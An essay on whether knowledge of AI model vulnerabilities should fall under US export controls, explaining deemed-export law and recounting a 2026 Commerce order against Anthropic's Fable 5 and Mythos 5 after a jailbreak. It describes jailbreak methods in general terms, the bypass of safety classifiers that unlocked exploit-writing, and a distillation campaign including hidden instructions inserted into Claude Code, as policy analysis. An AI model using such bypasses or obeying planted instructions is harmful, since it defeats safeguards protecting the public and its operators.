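# Should Knowledge of AI Model Vulnerabilities Be a Controlled Export?

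## How sharing knowledge can count as an export

Export controls limit which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, and who may receive them. Governments use them to keep weapons, and civilian products with military uses, away from rival states and armed groups. In the United States, the controls also apply to some exchanges that take place entirely within the country, known in law as "deemed exports". For example, if an engineer in Texas explains a controlled manufacturing process to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, the explanation can legally count as an export to China.

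In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the idea to two of Anthropic's AI models, after a report that researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. The order raised the more general question of whether the government should license knowledge about the weaknesses and dangerous abilities of AI models, as it licenses designs for advanced machinery. The dispute concerns techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, tests of whether a model can help someone do serious harm, and access to the file of numbers that makes up the model. Much of the dispute depends on small points of definition.

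### From scope to licence

As Cremean explains in *AI Export Controls* (2025), the US Treasury handles economic sanctions, the State Department licenses weapons sales, and the Commerce Department covers "dual-use" items, meaning commercial products that also have military or similar uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives Commerce its authority, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

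An exporter's first step under the EAR is to check whether the regulations cover an item. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, part 734 of the rules, every item located in the United States is "subject to the EAR". The rules also cover every item of US origin, wherever it is, and some foreign products that contain enough American content or are made using American technology or equipment. An "item" can be a physical commodity, software or "technology", which here means a kind of information. Even an office chair is subject to the EAR, but BIS warns exporters that this doesn't necessarily mean an item needs an export licence.

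The second stage is classification. The Commerce Control List describes the items that concern the government, each under a code known as an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The letter in the code shows the type of item, so 5D002 covers certain encryption software and 5E002 covers the related technology. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99, and most of it needs no licence for most destinations. A company unsure how to classify its product can ask BIS, which has 14 calendar days to answer. BIS can also place new technologies that fit no entry in a temporary series, 0Y521, while it decides on a permanent classification.

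Whether a listed item needs a licence also depends on its destination, so the same item may need one for China but not for Canada. Each entry on the list gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security, missile technology or anti-terrorism. The exporter looks these up on the Commerce Country Chart, which lists licensing requirements by destination and reason for control, according to the University of Montana. If the chart shows a requirement, the exporter needs a licence unless a written exception applies.

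The last stage concerns the customer and the intended use. No list can cover every harmful use, so the EAR also contain "catch-all" controls, which require a licence even for an unlisted item if it is going to a prohibited user or for a prohibited purpose. An exporter who knows or has reason to know of such a purpose must apply for a licence even if no one has asked them to.

BIS can also settle the matter itself with an "is-informed" letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS can send such a letter confidentially, without first amending the control list or consulting the public. In the version that covers products made abroad, two senior officials can give the notice or have someone else give it, and they must confirm an oral notice in writing within two working days.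 The notice takes effect immediately. Under a rule from BIS (2008), a company may not let a shipment continue even if the goods are already in transit when the notice arrives. The June 2026 order was an is-informed letter.

### The deemed-export rule

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines "export" to include both sending an item out of the United States and passing "technology" or source code, but not object code, to a foreign person inside the country. Passing it to a foreign person counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. According to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*, the justification is that working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information. Someone who has learned a process can take that knowledge home without customs detecting it.

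The rule's terms are narrower than the everyday words, and most of the current definitions date from a reform by BIS (2016). "Technology" is information "necessary" for developing, producing or using an item, or for tasks such as installing, maintaining and repairing it. It can take any form, from a blueprint to a spoken remark. The official list of forms includes "models", but the word does not refer to AI models. It was on the list by 1996 at the latest, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The export rules do not cover information outside the definition of technology, however sensitive it is.

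Even for a listed product, the controls may cover only part of the know-how. Many entries apply to the technology "required" for the product, which BIS defines as the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. In the agency's example, a product is listed only if it operates at 400 MHz or above. Production methods A, B and C can produce a version that runs at 399 MHz, and adding D and E raises the speed to 400 MHz or more. Only D and E are "required" technology, so that entry doesn't restrict who can be taught A, B and C.

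Source code is a program in the form that people write and read. Object code is the same program after a compiler has converted it into a form that a machine can run. Sending either one abroad can be an export, but only source code can give rise to a deemed export. The rule gives no reason for excluding object code. The most likely reason is that people can run a compiled program without learning how it works, but can learn this by reading the source code. The distinction is imperfect because a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, though the Harvard Law Review essay calls the process challenging and inefficient. Similar logic applies to hardware. The University of Pittsburgh's *Export (EAR 734.2(b)(1) and ITAR 120.17)* tells staff that a foreign national in the United States may operate a controlled machine without a licence, but that disclosing the technology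 behind it to that person may require one.

Sharing knowledge counts as an export when it involves a "release". Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, this happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" technology or source code, or when somebody passes the technology or code on in speech or writing. A visitor who walks past a machine and learns nothing about how to build it has therefore not received a release. BIS explained in 2016 that merely seeing an item briefly is not necessarily enough. A person who hands over a password or decryption key, knowing that it will lead to an unauthorised release, needs the same permission as for handing over the technology itself.

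A "foreign person" is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder) or a protected individual, a category that includes refugees and people with asylum. Foreign companies and governments are also foreign persons. For someone with more than one passport, only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency matters, so an engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The State Department's arms rules are stricter. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, they treat a release as an export to every country whose citizenship the person holds or has ever held.

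### Published information and fundamental research

BIS has placed much technical knowledge outside the scope of the EAR, so the control list does not apply to it. This includes information in patents and what students learn in ordinary catalogue courses. The exclusions that matter most to researchers are those for published information and fundamental research.

Under section 734.7, unclassified technology or software counts as "published", and is therefore not subject to the EAR, once the public can get it and pass it on without restriction. Making it available in a library, at an open conference or on a public website is enough, and the section requires no waiting period or approval. Researchers also need no licence to send a manuscript to a foreign co-author or journal editor if they intend the work to be published.

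Some information remains controlled even after it is published. This includes some encryption software, unless its source code meets extra conditions. A printed book of encryption source code is not subject to the EAR, but the same code on a disk may be. Files ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool to make a firearm or its frame also remain controlled. These exceptions show that BIS can narrow the exclusion for particular kinds of published information when it sees a reason to.

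The fundamental research exclusion came out of a long political argument. The Bucy report, a 1976 Defense Science Board study, set off a debate in Washington over restraints on scientific communication, according to *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a 1985 article in *Physics Today*. In December 1982, after a National Academy of Sciences panel had reported on the subject, the White House ordered a review in *Scientific Communication and National Security*. The stated aim was a policy for protecting sensitive but unclassified scientific information.

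President Reagan issued a policy in September 1985 that favored openness instead. National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. If national security required control over the results of such work at federally funded universities and laboratories, the government was to classify them. Otherwise, they were to stay open.

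The directive banned restrictions "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", according to the text reproduced in UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, a guide to research contracts between universities and companies. Export-control law is based on statute, so the directive could not by itself exempt research from the EAR. At the time, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned of a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum.

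Researchers today rely on section 734.8 of the EAR, under which technology or software that arises from fundamental research, and that the researchers intend to publish, is not subject to the regulations. The definition of fundamental research resembles the one in NSDD-189 but does not require federal funding or a university setting, so research inside a company can qualify. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, work meant for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it.

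Researchers can lose the exclusion by accepting certain conditions. If a sponsor has the right to block publication, the researchers are no longer free to publish, and the exclusion doesn't apply. A sponsor may still review a draft to make sure it doesn't reveal the sponsor's own confidential information, or delay it briefly to protect patent rights. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) tells its staff that a project also falls outside the exclusion if it accepts citizenship restrictions on who may join the team. A laboratory that agrees to keep foreign nationals off a project as a precaution therefore gives up the rule that would have let them work on it without a licence.

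Research can also lose the exclusion without any outside sponsor being involved. According to BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, once a researcher or company decides to keep a result restricted or proprietary, that result becomes subject to the EAR if it is otherwise within their scope. If researchers have accepted restrictions on their work, it can qualify for the exclusion again when those restrictions expire. Work can also still qualify after US government review if the researchers submit to the review voluntarily and release the work in line with the outcome.

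The exclusion covers only the results of research. The University of Hawaii warns that if a sponsor supplies controlled data, foreign members of the team may still be barred from seeing it, even though anyone can see the findings.

### Three engineers and one technology

Suppose a laboratory in the United States works on a controlled manufacturing process. The process is proprietary, so neither exclusion applies. Its entry on the control list requires a licence for every destination except Canada. The same pattern appears in the official questions and answers in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 734* (2001), which BIS issued under its earlier name, the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA). The laboratory hires a Chinese citizen and a Canadian citizen, both on work visas, and a second Chinese citizen who holds a green card.

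The laboratory needs a licence before it explains the process to the first engineer, because she is a foreign person and the explanation is a release that counts as an export to China. The Canadian is also a foreign person, so teaching him the process is a deemed export to Canada, but this technology doesn't require a licence for Canada. The engineer with the green card is not a foreign person, so telling her about the process is not an export, even though she is a Chinese citizen.

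Small changes in the facts can alter these answers. If the first engineer obtains a green card, the laboratory no longer needs a licence for her. The Canadian's position stays the same even if he was born in China and became a Canadian citizen later. If the laboratory posts the whole process on its public website, it can discuss what it has posted with all three. The laboratory also needs no licence for the first engineer to operate the machines, as long as nobody shows her the technology behind them.

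BIS could send the laboratory an is-informed letter requiring a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country. The laboratory would then need a licence for the Canadian too, and only the green-card holder could continue as before. Commerce made roughly this distinction when it wrote to Anthropic in June 2026.

### Jailbreaks, evaluations and weights

Companies that offer AI models to the public train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help breaking into a computer network. Many also run separate filters that check what users send and what the model returns. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past these safeguards. It is often just text, such as a prompt that presents the forbidden request as part of a story or splits it into harmless-looking pieces. A narrow jailbreak works for one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works for a whole class of them.

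A jailbreak gives users access to an ability that the model already has but the developer tried to block. According to Mayer Brown, the concern behind the June 2026 order was a bypass that unlocked a model's ability to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. The technique may fit on a page, and one person can explain the gist to another in conversation. Once the developer learns of the technique, it can try to block it.

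A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help with serious harm. A tester might ask the model hard questions about handling pathogens, or give it a deliberately vulnerable computer system to attack, and then score its performance. The evaluation includes the tasks, the reference answers, the software that runs the test and the results, and some of these are more sensitive than others. An attacker can learn little from a score except which model is worth trying. The reference answers to a good test on biological weapons could help someone cause harm without using an AI model at all. Leaking the answers also spoils the test, since a model trained on them may score well without having the underlying skill.

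In practice, evaluations and jailbreaks overlap. A tester who wants to know the worst a model can do often has to get past its refusals, so a thorough evaluation report may contain a working jailbreak.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns during training. Together with the model's architecture, which determines how the numbers interact, they make up the entire working model. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, while a page of plain text takes a few thousand bytes. Nobody can memorise a file that large or learn much by reading it. The file is useful because it can be run. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can use the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot patch the copy or switch it off. This is normal for open-weight models, because anyone can download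 their weights.

Customers of a closed model, by contrast, send prompts to the developer's computers and get replies without ever seeing the weights. "Access to a model" can therefore mean either having the file that contains the weights or only being able to send the model prompts. One of the main legal disputes over the June 2026 order is whether letting someone prompt a model counts as a release.

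Model weights are the only items in dispute that have had their own entry on the Commerce Control List. The Biden administration created the entry, 4E091, in a January 2025 rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, and it does not enforce it, but the BIS text of the regulations still contained references to 4E091 in August 2026.

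## The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed the restrictions through an is-informed letter to a single developer, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. At the time, the department was not enforcing any control list entry that covered AI models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The restrictions lasted 18 days.

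### A voluntary scheme and two new models

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed several agencies to design a voluntary scheme for reviewing the most advanced models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models had strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The section setting up the scheme stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

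The agencies had until 1 August to finish this work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the order did not define a covered frontier model. Anthropic therefore had no finished scheme to follow when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that administration officials still complained that the company had failed to "honor" the order.

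The two products share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked anything that looked like help with hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It called these extra refusals a "safety margin".

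Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups worked with Anthropic for thousands of hours in total to attack Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that none of them found a universal jailbreak. The company said at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

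It is less clear whether the government approved the release. Anthropic told Axios that it had received explicit approval to deploy Fable 5. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said only that officials had notice of the release and did not object.

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A couple of weeks before the June letter, the administration had threatened export controls over an earlier release of Mythos. The White House said Anthropic had given a foreign organisation linked to China's ruling party access to the model. Someone close to the company told Axios that it had cut off that customer,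 a global telecoms firm, without needing the threat.

### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts had led the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

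Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined a series of tense calls with officials including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to a Politico account relayed by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. President Trump signed off on the restrictions, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

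Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5. The company's other models stayed online. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government bodies in allied countries lost the new models without warning or any remedy under their contracts.

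Amazon's report may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a person familiar with the matter who said suspicions about a China-linked group with access to Mythos also played a part. That would help explain why the letter also covered Mythos 5, even though the reported bypass concerned Fable 5.

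### What the letter required

Lutnick told Amodei that Anthropic must apply for an individual licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, carried in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The requirement applied until further notice and expressly included deemed exports, so it covered Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States, whatever their nationality, except those with green cards. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

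He cited two legal powers. The first was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert quoted in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dawn, said Commerce had never used the provision before. The second was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

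Lutnick wrote that officials feared such users could deploy the models. The Harvard Law Review essay observes that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve, and Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Mayer Brown found some factual basis for the fear in public reports of the models' hacking abilities, but found no precedent for using these powers to restrict every foreign person in the world. The provision concerns spies in a handful of hostile countries, but the order also restricted people such as a British engineer in San Francisco.

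Commerce had sent is-informed letters before, mostly to makers of semiconductors and chip-making equipment. Those letters typically concerned sales to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. They were often the first step towards a public rule. The Anthropic letter applied to a product that anyone could use over the internet, and lawyers dispute whether such use is an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the order on 23 June.

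### Access to the models and knowledge of the flaw

Knowledge of a flaw prompted the order, but the order controlled access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by requiring a licence for the models themselves. No published account of the letter mentions a limit on who could read Amazon's report or hear about the technique.

From the evening of 12 June, Anthropic needed a licence before it could let any engineer who was a Chinese citizen on a work visa send Fable 5 a prompt. But the letter did not require a licence for a colleague to describe Amazon's technique to that engineer. Anthropic also gave the report to an outside security expert, Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who discussed her reading of it in the press and in a blog post within days.

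A control on access stops people from using a model even if they know how to get past its safeguards. If the government instead controlled knowledge of the technique, the model could stay online while officials tried to limit who learned of the weakness. Commerce restricted access, so the episode is direct evidence of the effects of that kind of control. It is much weaker evidence about licensing jailbreak techniques or evaluation results, because nobody tried that.

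Officials' explanations also suggest that they worried mainly about the model's abilities. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that one official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. Fixing one bypass would not have met that condition. An official also said the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats, because none exceeded Mythos' level.

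Still, the order could affect how people handle knowledge of flaws. A company reported a weakness to the government, and the product was offline about a day later. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) described a growing concern that the government was creating unwritten rules for AI security research, even though the letter set no rules for such research.

### How serious was the bypass?

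David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the administration's version in a post on X on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken through the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks said the government then issued the control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the flaw. In a passage Rozenshtein quotes, Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

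Senior officials likewise told Politico that export controls had been a last resort, Fortune (2026) reported. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic at first responded that the problem was not real and that the company would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

BIS Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler defended the decision before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model, but would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. If Kessler was right, officials either completed that evaluation in less than a day or had begun it before Amazon called. The second is plausible given the earlier dispute over Chinese access.

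Anthropic argued from the start that the finding was minor. In its 12 June statement, it said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few simple vulnerabilities, all already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The company called the jailbreak narrow and said that if the whole industry withdrew models over such findings, nearly all new releases would halt.

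On 30 June Anthropic published a fuller comparison. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 had identified. Fable 5 had written code to demonstrate an attack in only one case. Anthropic tested eight other models on that case, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much less capable model. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work that the company's classifiers block as a safety margin.

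Moussouris told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, and that the researchers had asked questions defenders normally ask. Alex Stamos, another security specialist, had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute and said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company's position.

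Anthropic has the better evidence about what Amazon found. It named the models it had tested and what they could do, while the administration does not appear to have published any comparable test. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, on its own product. Matching the results in the report also doesn't rule out that a determined attacker could have got more out of Fable 5 with the same technique. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and the government has not publicly shown otherwise.

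Anthropic also pointed to the modest results the bypass had produced, while officials were thinking about the much more powerful model behind the safeguards. Whether a narrow bypass is a warning of a broader one depends on how the safeguards work, and the administration offered no public argument on that point.

### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, this time to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), he wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place for trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The partners were more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies.

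Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex or to their foreign employees. The exemption also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, whom the first letter had barred two weeks earlier. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

Fable 5 remained under control, so for four days a foreign engineer at Anthropic needed a licence to use it but not to use Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. This was probably because Mythos 5 was going to a list of known organisations, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5. On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

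Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5 returned to a set of US organisations, while Anthropic continued to negotiate access for its other partners at home and abroad.

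The main technical change was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure does not measure resistance to jailbreaks in general. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

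According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published its own verdict, so the claim rests on the word of the company under review. If it is accurate, Commerce's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the order. The order could still have been reasonable, because even strong safeguards sometimes fail and officials were worried about what these were meant to block.

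Anthropic also made several commitments to the government:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials expanded early access to both the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to work with the government's testers.
- It will notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the fixes.
- It will set aside computing power and create dedicated teams for joint research.
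- It will help to develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Under these commitments, more people in government will learn about flaws, and sooner. Anthropic invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

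### Questions from Congress

Kessler had come to the House committee to discuss his agency's budget. In his prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked for enforcement funding to rise from $122 million to $301 million and did not mention Anthropic, but members raised the case. He told them that no interagency review had taken place before the June letter and that the rules did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but BIS can impose a new licence requirement through an is-informed letter without their formal agreement.

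When pressed on whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that this work belonged to CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department, but did not describe what CAISI had found. The public record therefore contains no technical assessment supporting the order and no sign that other departments had formally tested the reasoning behind it.

Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward if the executive order's scheme was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the scheme. The order had disclaimed any mandatory licensing, but a developer that ignored the voluntary scheme now had reason to expect a letter. Kessler also said he expected the administration to produce public rules for the whole industry (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic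 LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

Five senators asked for those standards in a letter dated 3 August (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They asked whether the administration would again use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States, how a company could contest such a decision, and how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak or a fixable vulnerability from a capability that posed an unacceptable risk. They gave the administration 30 days to answer.

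## The case for controlling this knowledge

Supporters of control begin with the observation that true information can be dangerous to spread. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or helps someone to cause it. His examples include the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a blueprint for a thermonuclear bomb. Few people object when a government keeps such things secret. Applied to AI models, the argument for control has five steps:

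1. Some models can help people do serious harm, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws.
2. When a developer offers such a model to the public, only its safeguards stop users from reaching those abilities.
3. A technique that defeats the safeguards is therefore worth as much to an attacker as the abilities themselves.
4. Nobody can recall the technique once it has spread.
5. The state already licenses who may receive sensitive technical knowledge, so it should use that system here.

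Different people make different parts of this argument. Trump administration officials applied much of it to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although they restricted the models rather than the technique. Several think tanks and security specialists want the government to treat model weights as national-security assets. Some AI safety researchers cite the deemed-export rule as a precedent for restricting research.

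### Why a bypass might be worth as much as the model

The officials' case depends on how Anthropic's two products, Fable 5 and Mythos, are related. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (Tsai, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former AI czar: "Fable is Mythos with guardrails." Sacks said that if the guardrails failed, people who shouldn't have Mythos's hacking abilities would get them. A criminal who could never join the short list of Mythos partners could sign up for Fable 5 and paste in text that bypasses the guardrails. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks also said that Anthropic itself had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He found it hard to see how a bypass that let people use such a weapon could fail to be serious.

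This reasoning works best for a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic says Amazon's technique was narrow. Supporters of control can answer that officials who hear of a bypass on Thursday evening cannot know by Friday how far it extends. The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless puts the government's case this way: "stop the deemed export first and adjudicate the technical merits later" (Loveless, *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, 2026). Loveless calls that case persuasive but leaves open how serious a flaw must be and who should decide.

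One of the two possible mistakes is also easier to undo. If the government restricts a model over a flaw that turns out to be minor, it can lift the restriction, as it did after 18 days. If it waits and the flaw turns out to be serious, it can't make attackers forget the technique. That is a good reason for a short pause while someone investigates, but it becomes weaker as the weeks pass, because the investigation should by then have produced an answer and legitimate users are still going without the product.

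Officials also needed a power they could use the same day. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, finds no alternative as direct as export control. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which underpins many US sanctions, requires the president to declare a national emergency over a threat that comes at least largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act mainly lets the government direct companies to fill defence orders, so it is poorly suited to withdrawing a product already on sale. No agency has a general power to recall AI software.

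BIS, by contrast, already has licensing staff, investigators and the power to fine. In his July testimony, Kessler said its mission was to protect the "crown jewels" of the American economy, and that its penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Swift reported that he also presented the June restrictions as a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models. On that account, the letter was a stopgap until the government could write better rules.

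### What Chinese companies have already taken

Controlling this knowledge is worthwhile only if hostile states would seek it out and use it. In a September 2026 joint advisory, three US security agencies presented evidence that Chinese companies go to great lengths to copy American models (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of large-scale "distillation", or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. They said the six companies had drawn billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

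The companies tried to avoid detection by sending requests through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", sharing subscriptions among teams of developers, and switching automatically to another route when one stopped working. MiniMax inserted hidden instructions to make Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, identify itself as a MiniMax product. Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

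Yusuf Mahmood, who works on AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee in April that Anthropic had counted more than 16 million such exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Mahmood, 2026, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). He estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones. With a lead that short, even a modest delay could matter.

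Supporters of control could also use the advisory to answer Anthropic's defence of Fable 5. Anthropic had pointed out that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities that Amazon reported. If Moonshot built its models partly from Claude's answers, Kimi's skill could result from earlier leakage and be a reason to prevent more. But the advisory names Kimi-K2 and Kimi-K3, not K2.7, and does not show where Kimi learned to find software flaws.

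The advisory is strong evidence of what Chinese companies want, but weaker support for licensing knowledge. The companies collected answers through accounts and proxies, so a rule about whom an engineer in California may talk to would not have stopped them. The agencies mainly recommend that American companies detect suspicious use, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with one another. They also want allied countries to join that exchange, so more people, some of them foreign, would learn how the attacks work.

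### Weights, evaluations and jailbreaks

Theft of model weights is the clearest case of a loss that nobody can reverse. Mahmood told the committee that a thief avoids the cost of training and can use stolen weights at once, whereas stolen trade secrets often take much more work. Anthropic's security chief said in 2023 that protecting "that one file" took up almost half of his thinking time. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the greatest danger is the theft of models that companies use internally and have not yet released.

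Those who want the state to step in doubt that companies will protect weights well enough on their own. The security company Irregular worked with the research organisation RAND on a report that identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. A later proposal published by the Institute for Progress (IFP) builds on that report. According to the proposal, a company suffers only a fraction of the harm when a foreign state compromises its model, and one that spends heavily on security can fall behind rivals that don't. Under the proposal, a national effort would secure "strategic AI assets", including by screening staff who can reach sensitive systems. Unlike a deemed-export rule, which starts from citizenship, screening assesses each person individually.

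The argument for controlling evaluations draws on what Bostrom calls an "attention hazard". An attacker has many possible ways to do harm and must search for the ones most likely to work. Pointing out the best ones shortens the search, even if each is already public. Bostrom adds that the better defenders become at finding their own worst weaknesses, the more their conclusions could help an enemy.

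A good dangerous-capability evaluation is a list of the main obstacles to causing harm. To write a test on biological weapons, for example, specialists have to decide which steps are hardest for a beginner. Someone who obtained the questions without the answers would still learn which problems to solve first.

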